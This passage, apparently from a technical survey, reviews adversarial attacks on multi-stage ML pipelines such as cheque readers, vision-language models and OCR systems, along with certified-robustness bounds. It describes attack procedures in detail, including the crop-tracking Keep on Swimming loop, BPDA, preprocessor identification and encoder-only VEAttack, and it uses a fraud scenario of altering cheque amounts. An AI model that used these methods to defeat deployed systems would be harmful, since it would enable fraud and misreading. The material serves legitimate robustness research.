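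The bound is also easy to get wrong by leaving out a step. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which no weight matrix increases the distance between inputs. If each matrix is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales every feature to a standard size across a batch of inputs, the Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially with depth. The proof uses two nearly identical batches, one of which has a faint extra direction of variation. The rescaling magnifies this difference layer by layer until the outputs are far apart. In experiments on three image datasets, noise that added new directions reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. The theorem assumes rescaling by the current batch's statistics, while deployed networks usually use averages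 stored during training, so it doesn't describe them exactly. But it shows that checking the weights layer by layer can miss an instability in the whole network.

A floor on shrinking is more useful to an attacker. In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these lists into the format of the language model. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, consider a linear connecting layer with weight matrix W. If an attack changes the encoder's features by Δz, the language model's input changes by Δz × W. Multiplying by W cannot shrink any vector by more than its smallest singular value, σ. Applying this to the list for each patch and adding up the squares gives

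‖Δz × W‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖.

The floor is above zero only if W reduces no nonzero change to zero, which requires W to output at least as many numbers as it takes in. In the case Mei and colleagues describe, W turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it meets this requirement. They measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear layer with that value would preserve at least about 60% of the length of any change. LLaVA-1.5 joins its two parts with two linear layers and a nonlinear function between them, so the proposition applies to it only loosely. For a crop, the floor is zero because any change outside the cropped area is discarded.

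Even a high floor does not guarantee a different answer. In the two-number example, if h2's input changes by (1, −0.2), the score changes by 0.2 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0 and the answer stays the same. The same is true of a change a thousand times as large. A language model's preference for one answer over another is likewise a single number computed from many thousands of numbers, so to a first approximation there are always directions of change that leave it unchanged, and others that make the model more certain of the right answer. The proposition shows that a linear connecting layer can't erase the attack. It doesn't show that the language model will then answer wrongly, though in Mei and colleagues' tests it often did.

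### Steps without useful gradients

The calculus above assumes that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, but many pipelines contain steps for which this is false. A threshold that turns a score into "accept" or "reject" gives the same output after almost any small change, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. The attacker's gradient calculation therefore returns zeros, even if a small change to the input would flip the decision. A crop has a usable gradient inside a fixed box, but that gradient does not account for changes to the input that move the box.

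Text passed between models has a similar effect. Suppose the upstream model always writes the token with the highest score, and "25" scores 3.1 while "26" scores 2.4. An alteration that narrows the gap by 0.6 has no effect on the downstream model, but one that narrows it by 0.8 changes the amount from 25 to 26. If the upstream model instead chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, even the smaller alteration raises the chance of "26" from 33% to about 48%, counting only these two tokens.

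Whether an attack reaches the final output also depends on how the upstream model handles text. Collado and Stangl suggest attacking a system in which one model extracts quotations from a document and another uses them to answer a question. If the first model copies a passage word for word, it passes on the attacker's wording unchanged. Paraphrasing would probably destroy an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, though an attack that depends on meaning might survive.

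A zero gradient makes the search harder without making the system safe. Collado and Stangl discuss three ways around it, each of which needs something the attacker may lack:

- The attacker can run the real step forwards but substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a method called BPDA. For a threshold, a steep S-shaped curve will do. For a whole model, the approximation is the very proxy that the attacker couldn't build.
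- If h1 behaves like a random transformation, the attacker can sample many versions of it and average the gradients. This requires knowing roughly what the transformation does.
- The attacker can ignore gradients and search with queries to the complete system. Collado and Stangl tried this with an attack called HopSkipJump, which did make the system read a cheque for 25.86 as 100.00, but the alteration was too obvious to fool a person.

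### One input that must fool two checks

In some systems, an error reaches the final output only if the altered input fools two components, for example when two fraud detectors must both approve a payment. Suppose a fraction a of altered inputs fools one detector and a fraction b fools the other. The fraction that fools both then lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, 80 attacks in 100 fool one check and 70 fool the other. The checks stop 20 and 30 attacks respectively, so together they stop at most 50, and at least 50 fool both. At most 70 can fool both, because only 70 fool the stricter check. If the checks were independent, 56 would fool both. Models that learned the same non-robust features should fail on the same inputs, which moves the number closer to 70 and means the second check adds less protection than its individual results suggest.

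These limits hold only if a and b refer to the same altered inputs. Suppose one check fails when part of an image gets slightly brighter, and the other fails when that part gets slightly darker. An attacker who tailors a separate image to each check succeeds every time, so a = b = 1. The formula would then give certain success against both checks, even though no single image fools both.

Suppose an attacker must fool two checks with a single change, where both scores are linear with gradients of length 1, both margins are 1, and the gradients meet at an angle θ. Fooling either check alone takes a change of length 1. The shortest change that fools both points halfway between the gradients and has length √(2/(1 + cos θ)). This length is 1 if the gradients coincide, 1.41 if they are perpendicular, and 2 if cos θ is −0.5. If the gradients point in opposite directions, no change fools both. An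 unrelated second check, with a gradient perpendicular to the first, therefore makes the required change only 41% longer for an attacker who knows both, and doubling the length takes four mutually perpendicular checks.

An attacker with a proxy for only one check can follow only that check's gradient. To flip the other check as well, they need a perturbation of length 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two checks' gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, moving in this direction never flips the other check. Adding an unrelated check is therefore a weak defence against an attacker with full knowledge, but it may be a strong one against an attacker with a proxy for only one check.

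### What certificates can prove about a whole pipeline

Worst-case guarantees, unlike success rates, can be combined without assuming that the models' errors are independent. If an attacker can move h1's output by at most 0.1, and no change of up to 0.1 in that output changes h2's answer, then the attacker can't change the pipeline's final answer.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives a formula for how much the input to a chain of stages can safely change. Each stage i has a gain g_i, the most it can multiply a change, and a margin m_i, the largest change it tolerates. This limit is the smallest value, over all stages, of m_i divided by the product of the gains upstream of stage i. For example, if a stage that doubles every change feeds a threshold with a margin of 0.3, the input can safely change by less than 0.15.

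A threshold that doesn't flip has a gain of zero in this scheme, because its output is the same as it would have been without the error. Later stages then receive unchanged input, so their margins don't matter. In Koomullil's example of a seven-stage document-retrieval pipeline, the first stage sets the budget at 0.12, even though a later stage has a margin of only 0.08. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem for two stages, but the general version has only a written proof. A larger gap is that Koomullil obtains the 0.12, a distance between the lists of numbers that represent queries, by testing a finite set of paraphrases. An attacker can write a query outside that set, and without a separate bound on the model that converts text into numbers, nothing limits how far that query moves the representation.

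Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, certified the robustness of complete pipelines for reading road signs. Several neural networks, called sensors, process the same image. Some estimate the probability that it shows a particular sign, such as a stop sign, and others estimate the probability that it has an attribute, such as an octagonal border. A reasoning component called a Markov logic network then combines the estimates using weighted rules, for example that a stop sign must be octagonal. The certificate first bounds how much each sensor's probability can move when the image changes by at most C_I, then shows that movements within those bounds change the final probability by at most C_E.

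The link from image to sensors uses randomised smoothing, which averages a sensor's output over many copies of the image with random noise added, so that the averaged probability provably changes slowly as the image changes. If the probability is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an L2 change of 0.25 to the image can't bring it below about 0.78. For the link from sensors to final answer, Yang and colleagues prove that exact certification is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical problem, which has no known efficient method. They therefore assume that ordinary inference in the network is feasible and compute a bound that is safe but not exact. With 25 sensors this took 5.39 seconds per image.

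In one illustration, an attack might push the stop-sign sensor's probability as low as 0.3, so that sensor cannot be certified on its own. If the probabilities from the sensors for the octagon and the word "STOP" are certain to stay above 0.9, the rules can keep the final probability of a stop sign above 0.7. The pipeline is then provably more robust than its main classifier, which counts against the general claim that a system is as weak as its weakest component.

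The measured benefit was smaller than the illustration suggests. With the best noise setting for each method, the pipeline had a certified correct answer for 96.0% of test images under an L2 budget of 0.12, compared with 90.8% for a smoothed classifier without rules. At a budget of 1.00, the pipeline had 62.5% and the classifier 61.7%. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 4/255 of the range gives an L2 length of about 0.87. The rules helped far more when the noise setting was too low for the attack. With a noise standard deviation of 0.12 and a budget of 0.50, the pipeline had certified correct answers for 73.2% of images, and the classifier without rules had none.

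These guarantees hold only for changes within the L2 budget, which a sticker on a road sign can easily exceed, and only with 99.9% confidence, because the smoothing relies on random samples. An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the bound lets every sensor move by its maximum in the most harmful direction at once, and a single altered image may be unable to cause that.

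Every component also needs its own certificate. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to financial news, they had no good way to certify the language models that read the articles, so they assumed a limit on how far an attacker could move those models' outputs. With a limit of 0.5, the pipeline was certifiably correct in 100% of cases, compared with 94.7% without rules. With a limit of 0.9, the figures were 58.8% and 38.4%. These results show how much change in the models' outputs the reasoning component can tolerate, but not how much change an altered article could cause. A company that buys a closed model as one stage of its pipeline also lacks a certified limit on how far an attacker could move that model's outputs.

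*GenOS* (2026) provides certificates for pipelines of language models, but for a different purpose. It bounds how much a code-generation pipeline's behaviour can change when a developer replaces a prompt, model or tool. The limits for the stages add up instead of multiplying. For example, if each of five stages differs from the old version by at most 3 percentage points, the probability of any given final outcome shifts by at most 15 percentage points. The guarantee can rest on samples as well as proofs, but samples of ordinary requests would be little help against an attacker, who looks for the rare requests on which the stages behave differently.

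## What can an attacker do with a proxy for only the last model?

An attacker with a copy of the cheque reader's digit model can find a faint change to the cropped image of the amount that makes the model read 79.12 as 100.00. But the attacker has to submit a whole cheque, and the segmenter selects the part that the digit model receives.

A small difference in the crop can ruin the attack. Suppose the segmenter cuts out a box 200 pixels wide and the digit model stretches every crop to a width of 384 pixels. A mark 190 pixels from the left edge of the box lands at about pixel 365. If the attacker's alteration makes the segmenter extend the box by 4 pixels on the right, the same mark lands at about pixel 358. The attacker tuned the alteration pixel by pixel, so a shift of 7 pixels may leave it no more effective than random noise.

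A fixed crop would cause no such trouble, but the segmenter's output depends on the picture, and so on the attack itself.

### Following the crop

Collado and Stangl designed an attack called Keep on Swimming, which checks the real segmenter at intervals and adjusts to what it finds. For the cheque reader, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the cheque through h1, and record the crop and its coordinates.
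2. Take K gradient steps on the crop, using the copy of h2, towards the chosen amount.
3. Paste the altered crop back into the cheque at the same coordinates.
4. Run the altered cheque through the whole system, and stop if it outputs the chosen amount.
5. Otherwise, compare the new crop's coordinates with the old ones. If they match, return to step 2 and continue with the same crop. If they don't, switch to the new crop and return to step 2.

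The attacker gives up after a fixed number of switches. After each switch, the new crop still contains most of the earlier alteration, because it comes from the altered cheque.

An attack of 200 gradient steps needs about 20 checks of h1 if K is 10, but only 4 if K is 50. With the larger K, though, the attacker may take up to 50 steps on a crop that h1 no longer produces.

The loop is not guaranteed to succeed. A change made for one box could move the crop to a second box, and a change made for the second could move it back. Collado and Stangl left convergence and the number of queries to future work, though they expect the attack to need far fewer queries than training a proxy for h1.

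Pasting also requires knowing where each part of h1's output came from in the input. An attacker can use a crop's coordinates to paste it back into the image, but can't paste an altered summary back into a document, even though both are text, because the summary doesn't correspond to a specific passage.

Finally, the attacker has to see h1's output for many altered inputs. If a bank's service returned only the final amount, the attacker could tell whether an attempt had worked but not where the crop had moved.

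### The cheque experiment

Collado and Stangl used CRAFT, a public model that locates text in pictures, as h1 and a public Microsoft model that reads handwriting as h2. They kept only cheques from which CRAFT had correctly extracted the amount, and made 20 attempts to change one amount into another.

They altered the crops with a method from *I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023). The method uses only the model's image encoder, not the decoder, which writes the text. It alters the picture until the encoder's output closely resembles its output for a different picture, such as one showing the target amount. The decoder then tends to write the text of that other picture.

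Collado and Stangl compared Keep on Swimming with two other ways of using this method. The plain attack alters the crop and pastes it back once. The crop-averaged attack takes a slightly larger area, makes 10 random crops that all contain the amount, and averages their gradients.

| Attack | Success | Edit distance, crop alone | Edit distance, full cheque | Mean squared error | Seconds per attack |
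|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 50 |
| Crop-averaged | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 375 |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 85 |

The edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's reading into the target amount. All figures are averages that include failed attempts.

The plain attack fails at the segmenter. The digit model's reading was on average less than one character edit from the target when the model received the altered crop directly, but 4.8 edits away when the same crop went through the segmenter as part of a full cheque. The digit model was the same in both cases, so the segmenter must have caused the difference. Turning 79.12 into 100.00 takes five edits, so if the other amounts were similar, the readings of unaltered cheques would have been about as far from the target.

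Keep on Swimming's average of 0.05 on the 20 crops means one wrong character in total, so it produced exactly the target amount on 19 of them. It succeeded on 16 of the 20 full cheques. The four failures were 22 edits from their targets in total, an average of 5.5 each, so they weren't near misses.

Component success was therefore 95% and end-to-end success 80%, which is fairly close to what the strong reading of the hypothesis predicts. The plain attack's results do not fit that reading. Its 20 crops had 14 wrong characters in total, so at least 6 crops must have been exactly right, but only one attack worked on the full cheque. On this evidence, the digit model's weakness carries over to the pipeline mainly when the attacker can observe the crops.

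Keep on Swimming did better than crop-averaging on every measure in the table, but the plain attack was faster and changed the picture less. The mean squared errors may understate how visible the alterations are, because they are averages over the whole cheque and the attack changes only the crop. If the amount occupies 2% of the picture, the error inside the crop is 50 times the figure in the table.

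### How much weight can 20 attempts bear?

The 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.1% to 25% for the plain attack, 9% to 49% for the crop-averaged attack and 56% to 94% for Keep on Swimming. Keep on Swimming is clearly the best of the three on these cheques, but its true success rate could be little more than half. It is unclear whether crop-averaging beats the plain attack. If the two were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one (one success against five) would occur about 18% of the time. The fall in edit distance from 4.8 to 2.25 suggests that averaging helped.

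The comparison favours Keep on Swimming in one respect, since that method checks the real system repeatedly and stops at the first success, while the other two paste in one finished alteration. If tries were independent, an attacker who ran the crop-averaged attack up to six times would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶). The actual rate would be lower, because an attack that fails on a cheque once is more likely to fail on it again. Six runs would also take about 38 minutes instead of 85 seconds. A fairer test would allow every method the same number of queries.

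A bigger limitation is that Collado and Stangl computed the attack on the encoder of the model they were attacking. They point out that a separate proxy could take its place, and that the choice doesn't affect the comparison because all three methods used the same encoder. The 80% figure does depend on it, because an attack computed on a different proxy would also have to transfer to the target. The attack is targeted, and targeted attacks rarely transferred in Liu and colleagues' tests. Nobody has measured how often this one would transfer to the cheque reader.

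Assuming that the attacker has an exact copy is realistic for some systems. Lapid and Sipper made adversarial pictures using a local copy of a popular captioning model, then sent them to the version hosted by the company Hugging Face. The hosted model produced the same wrong captions, even though Lapid and Sipper didn't know whether the company had modified it.

Collado and Stangl presented Keep on Swimming at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and said they were working on a more general version that could target systems in production. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or direct successor, so the evidence for the attack is still limited to one segmenter, one digit model and 20 attempts.

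### Averaging over possible first stages

An attacker who can't observe h1 can instead make an alteration that works for many versions of it. The crop-averaged attack is an example of expectation over transformation, a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t that might occur before the input reaches the model, then looks for an altered input x′ that maximises

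the average over t from T of log P(target | t(x′)),

minus a penalty for how different t(x′) looks from the transformed original. At every step, the attacker samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results.

This can work well. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would give each one a chosen wrong label even after random rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes of brightness. On average, the classifier gave that label to 96.4% of a photograph's transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photos taken from various angles.

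The same idea reached only 25% on the cheques. Ten random crops may have been too few, although Collado and Stangl say that these settings gave the best overall results they found. A more basic reason may be that the method treats the transformation as independent of the alteration. That is true of the turtle, whose pattern doesn't affect the camera's angle, but CRAFT's crop depends on how the attacker has altered the cheque. If the alteration always pushes the right edge of the box outwards, most of the random boxes that the method averages over never occur.

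Averaging over crops also makes the alteration more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration, which is consistent with the crop-averaged attack having the highest error in the table. An attacker could combine the two methods by following the crop and averaging only over small shifts around its current position, but Collado and Stangl did not test this.

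### Replacing the first stage when computing gradients

Another option is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which approximates the first stage only when computing gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed it to attack defences that clean up an image with a step g that has no useful gradient. Because the cleaned image g(x) is close to x, they computed the gradient as if g returned x unchanged. They used BPDA and other techniques against nine published defences. Seven of these relied on unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

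The attacker still has to run the real step in the forward pass. Using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

Collado and Stangl seem too strict in objecting that BPDA would need a good proxy for the segmenter. The substitute only has to supply a usable gradient, and for a crop the latest coordinates are enough. The attacker runs the real segmenter, then computes the gradient as if the segmenter were a fixed crop at that position. Keep on Swimming does almost exactly this when K = 1.

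A real proxy for the segmenter would still help the attacker. A fixed crop doesn't show which changes move the box, so the attacker can only react after it has moved. With a proxy, the attacker could penalize changes that move the box and try to keep it still from the start.

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, built a proxy of this kind for camera image processors, the chips that turn raw sensor data into colour pictures. Manufacturers keep the workings of these chips secret, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the chip. They had full access to the classifier that received the pictures.

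The first version of the network produced pictures that looked like the chip's, but its gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. It improved after further training on the real chip's outputs for several altered versions of each picture to be attacked. The attacks then made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label 93.5% of the time with one commercial chip and 94.4% with another.

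The attacks depended heavily on the chip, even though the classifier was the same throughout. Those made for the first chip caused any wrong answer only 28.4% of the time on the second, and those made for the second did so 34.3% of the time on the first. Perfect knowledge of the last model therefore helped the attacker much less when they had the wrong first stage. Phan and colleagues also exploited this dependence deliberately by making attacks that worked more than 92% of the time on the chosen chip and less than 5% of the time on the others.

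The extra training requires the real chip's output for altered versions of the pictures under attack. An attacker who owns the same camera can get this output easily, but getting it from an online service that limits queries is much harder.

### Identifying a standard first stage

Many first stages are routine operations, such as resizing, cropping or compressing a picture, rather than learned models. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) showed that an attacker can often identify such an operation from the system's final answers alone.

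The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change that reaches the classifier will alter one of the labels. To test a guess about the first stage, the attacker changes both pictures in a way that the guessed operation would erase. For example, if the guess is that the system crops off a border, the attacker alters pixels in that border. If many such changes leave both labels unchanged, the guess is almost certainly right.

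An attacker needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop and 70 to identify the quality setting of JPEG compression on models that Hugging Face hosts. Identifying a resize took 632 queries if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but 49 if they tried only the common sizes.

Knowing the first stage makes a large difference. The table shows the average L2 size of the changes that the query attack HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong answer, with and without this knowledge. The attacker had no copy of the classifier.

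| First stage | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| Noise removal by a neural network | 24.4 | 10.5 |

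The second resize made the uninformed attack about seven times weaker. The first resize keeps only about one pixel in 21, so an attacker who doesn't know which pixels it keeps wastes most of the alteration on pixels the system discards. Once the attacker knows, the resize provides almost no protection.

The attack was harder when the first stage was one of the two neural networks. Knowing the first stage still helped the attacker, but the alterations remained 4.4 times as large with the compressor, and 2.9 times as large with the noise remover, as with no first stage. In a targeted attack with another query method, QEBA, knowing the neural compressor reduced the size of the alterations only from 78.6 to 75.8.

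An attacker who also has a copy of the last model gains even more from identifying the first stage. Resizing and cropping are simple to reproduce, so the attacker can compute gradients through the complete pipeline, which turns partial proxy access into white-box access. But the identification method only chooses among candidates the attacker lists in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on fixed operations. A segmenter whose crop depends on the picture would be much harder to identify this way.

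A larger alteration can sometimes make up for not knowing the first stage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a file-type model that reads only selected bytes of each file. Attacks made on the public version transferred much less often when the deployed version selected bytes at positions unknown to the attacker. But nearly all the attacks succeeded once the alteration was larger than those used in training.

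### Querying the whole system

The last option is to ignore the system's internal structure and search for an adversarial input using only the final output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced an early method of this kind, the Boundary Attack, and tried it on two models from the company Clarifai. The attack starts with a large alteration that causes a wrong answer, then shrinks it step by step while the answer stays wrong.

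HopSkipJump belongs to the same family. When Collado and Stangl tried it on the cheque reader, the alteration was plainly visible. One reason, suggested by Sitawarin and colleagues' results, may be that most of a cheque's pixels never reach the digit model, so an attack that varies all of them wastes queries and alters far more of the picture than necessary. An attacker who knew roughly where the crop would fall could restrict the search to that area. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* applies similar reasoning to resizing. Its query attack jointly exploits weaknesses in the resizing step and the classifier, and most existing defences of the resizing step did not stop it.

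Text output makes the search harder. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that converts a page into text, using only the text it returned. They scored each attempt by how similar the output was to a reference text:

similarity = 2M / (total length of the two texts),

where M is the number of characters in matching blocks. The readings 25.86 and 100.00 share only the decimal point, so their similarity is 2 × 1/(5 + 6), or about 0.18. To estimate a gradient, Sun and colleagues changed all the pixels at once in random directions and recorded how the score moved. Ten directions cost 20 queries per step, plus one to check the result, whatever the size of the page. The system also compressed every page as a JPEG, which can wipe out small changes, so the test changes had to be fairly large.

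In a pilot, none of the nine completed pages reached the threshold for an untargeted success, a similarity of 0.05 or less to the original reading. The attack also failed to make the model write a chosen text. The threshold is strict, since a page with half its text wrong would still miss it. On some demonstration pages, the model repeated itself, stopped early or printed parts of its instructions. So far, the results suggest that disrupting the model's reading of a page is much easier than controlling it.

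Some attackers only need to disrupt the reading. In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) want to stop students from feeding screenshots of assignments to chatbots, so any unusable reading counts as a success. They tried three query attacks on text readers, again using only the recognised text, and ADBA consistently did more damage than the other two. A cheque fraudster, by contrast, needs the system to read a specific amount. *Ask, Attend, Attack* proposes a targeted attack that uses only the final text, but it is for image-to-text models in general, not for a pipeline with a separate segmenter.

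Newer document readers may remove the need for any of these methods. DeepSeek-OCR finds and reads text within a single model, and its weights are public. Sun and colleagues ran the model from those weights, but their attack used only its text output. A real attacker could also use the weights to compute gradients. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about a document without a separate text reader, computing gradients from the answers back to the page. If a bank replaced its segmenter and digit reader with one public model, an attacker could download the whole reader and would no longer have to guess where the crop will fall.

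## What can an attacker do with a proxy for only the first model?

An attacker who copies the first model instead of the last doesn't have to get an alteration past a segmenter or any other component, but it is hard to predict how the rest of the system will respond.

This kind of access is common because few companies train an image encoder from scratch. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a vision-language model, a system that answers questions or writes text about pictures. The developer takes a public encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and joins it to a language model through a connecting layer. Further training usually updates the connecting layer and the language model but not the encoder's weights, so the attacker can download an exact copy of the encoder. Many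 image classifiers also consist of a public encoder and a small private "head" that turns the encoder's output into a label.

Most systems resize a picture before encoding it. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that resizing or flipping weakens their attacks. But an attacker can often use Sitawarin and colleagues' method to identify a standard resize and then account for it.

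### Attacking the encoder alone

Mei and colleagues designed VEAttack for an attacker who has the encoder and nothing else. The version of CLIP they attack cuts a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. It outputs one list of numbers for each patch (the patch tokens) and one for the whole picture (the class token). If f(v) stands for the patch tokens of a picture v, the attack looks for the alteration δ within the budget that minimises

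cos(f(v + δ), f(v)),

the cosine similarity between the altered and original features. The attacker takes 100 steps of projected gradient descent without using the language model, the user's question or the correct answer, so one altered picture serves for every task. The similarity is at its maximum at the original picture, where its gradient is zero, so an attack of this kind has to start from a random point nearby.

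Earlier attacks on CLIP pushed the class token away from its original value. That makes sense against a classifier that reads the class token, but vision-language models typically pass only the patch tokens to the language model, and these attacks change the patch tokens only as a side effect. Mei and colleagues prove that if a class-token attack and a patch-token attack move their own targets equally far, the class-token attack changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√n times as much as the patch-token attack, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%.

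Their experiments support this. At a budget of 4/255, attacking the class token cut the caption score of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking the patch tokens cut it to 7.1. Attacking both cut it only to 10.5, presumably because moving the class token used up part of the budget.

The attack's strength also depends on the measure of distance. When Mei and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between the features instead of minimising their cosine similarity, the score fell only to 39.6. They suggest that the Euclidean version can concentrate the change in a few dimensions that barely affect the connecting layer's output, which the singular-value bound doesn't rule out.

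The table gives averages for three vision-language models at 4/255. The caption scores compare the output with human-written captions. TextVQA questions are about text in the picture, VQAv2 questions are general, and POPE questions are about whether particular objects are present.

| Task | Original score | Score after VEAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
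| Questions, TextVQA | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Objects, POPE | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

Mei and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on questions to the language model's attention weights, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to the output. For captions, the average weight was 0.10 on the image and 0.35 on the user's instructions. For VQAv2 questions, it was 0.08 on the image and 0.47 on the instructions.

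This is probably only part of the explanation. The weight on the image differs by just a fifth, and TextVQA also consists of questions, yet the attack did far more damage there than on VQAv2. Guessing may account for much of the difference. A model that can't make out the picture will still answer about half of yes-or-no questions correctly, but it can rarely guess the words on a shop sign. Pulfer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they attacked only the encoder of PaliGemma, Google's vision-language model, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions with a number as the answer.

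VEAttack also did less damage on VQAv2 than VT-Attack, an earlier method that ran for 1,000 steps. At the same budget, VT-Attack reduced average accuracy to 26.5%, compared with 36.3% for VEAttack.

### How much does it cost not to know the rest?

The strong reading of Collado and Stangl's hypothesis compares end-to-end success with component success, but an encoder has no component success to measure. It outputs features, which are neither right nor wrong until another model uses them. A workable substitute is to compare the attack with a white-box attack on the whole system. Pulfer and colleagues do this with a measure they call relative efficiency:

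(fall in performance from the encoder-only attack) / (fall from the white-box attack) × 100%.

The encoder-only attack was tested on the smallest version of DINOv2, a public encoder from Meta, with private heads for two tasks. Attacking the patch tokens reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%, compared with 0.0% for the white-box attack, so the relative efficiency was almost 100%. On segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object, the score fell from 81.4 to 11.6 with the encoder-only attack and to 9.2 with the white-box attack, a relative efficiency of 97%.

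By the same measure, Mei and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are more mixed. The strongest white-box attack they tested reduced the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 3.1, and VEAttack reduced it to 7.1, a relative efficiency of 96%. On TextVQA, the white-box attack reduced accuracy from 37.1% to zero, and VEAttack reduced it to 10.1%, a relative efficiency of 73%. Not knowing the language model therefore reduced the damage only slightly on captions, but by about a quarter on TextVQA.

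An attacker may accept that loss to gain speed and generality. VEAttack took 8.5 hours on the COCO captions, while the white-box attack would take an estimated 41.9 hours and have to be repeated for every task. White-box attacks transfer poorly between tasks. When Pulfer and colleagues used one against segmentation, the classifier that shared the encoder was still right 40.6% of the time.

All of these attacks are untargeted, and their success depends on the attacker having the right encoder.

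### What if the system uses a different encoder?

Mei and colleagues also attacked systems whose encoder differed from the attacker's copy. FARE and TeCoA are versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained. The table shows COCO caption scores. The budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA systems and 16/255 for the other two, compared with 4/255 in the main experiments.

| Encoder the attacker used | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
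|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 101.4 |

Attacks designed against standard CLIP hardly affected the system that used FARE, but attacks designed against FARE did serious damage to the system that used CLIP. Mei and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each attack moves the features. Faint patterns are enough to disrupt CLIP, but FARE's training has made it insensitive to them. To disrupt FARE, the attacker needs changes that move the features much further, and these also disrupt CLIP.

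This supports Awad and colleagues' conclusion that adversarially trained proxies produce more transferable attacks, but Djilani and colleagues found them worse against an ordinary network. One possible reason is that FARE started as CLIP, so the two are more closely related than separately trained networks are. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack made on FARE also worked much better than the one made on CLIP when both were used against MiniGPT-4, whose encoder is from another family.

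Qwen-VL lost only about a quarter of its score, even though its encoder is a larger CLIP-type model. Knowing the type of encoder is therefore much less useful than having the encoder itself.

In the FARE column, the attack made on TeCoA did more damage to the FARE system than the attack made on FARE itself. An attacker with an exact copy should be able to make an attack at least as strong as any other, so VEAttack had not found the best attack on FARE, and the score of 48.6 overstates how robust that system is.

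### Encoders that the vendor has trained further

If a vendor has continued training the encoder, the attacker has only the deployed version's parent. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, describe how the gradients drift apart. An encoder is a chain of m layers, and by the chain rule its gradient depends on the product of their Jacobians, J_m × … × J_1. Further training changes every factor, so the deployed encoder's gradient depends on

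(J_m + H_m) × … × (J_1 + H_1),

where the attacker doesn't know any of the changes H.

Small changes to the gradient at each layer can add up. If each of twelve layers turned the gradient by 5 degrees in the same direction, the total would be 60 degrees. The cosine between the two gradients would then be 0.5, and by the 1/cos θ rule the attacker would need twice the white-box budget. If the turns were in unrelated directions, they would add up to only about 17 degrees, and the attacker would need only about 5% more than the white-box budget.

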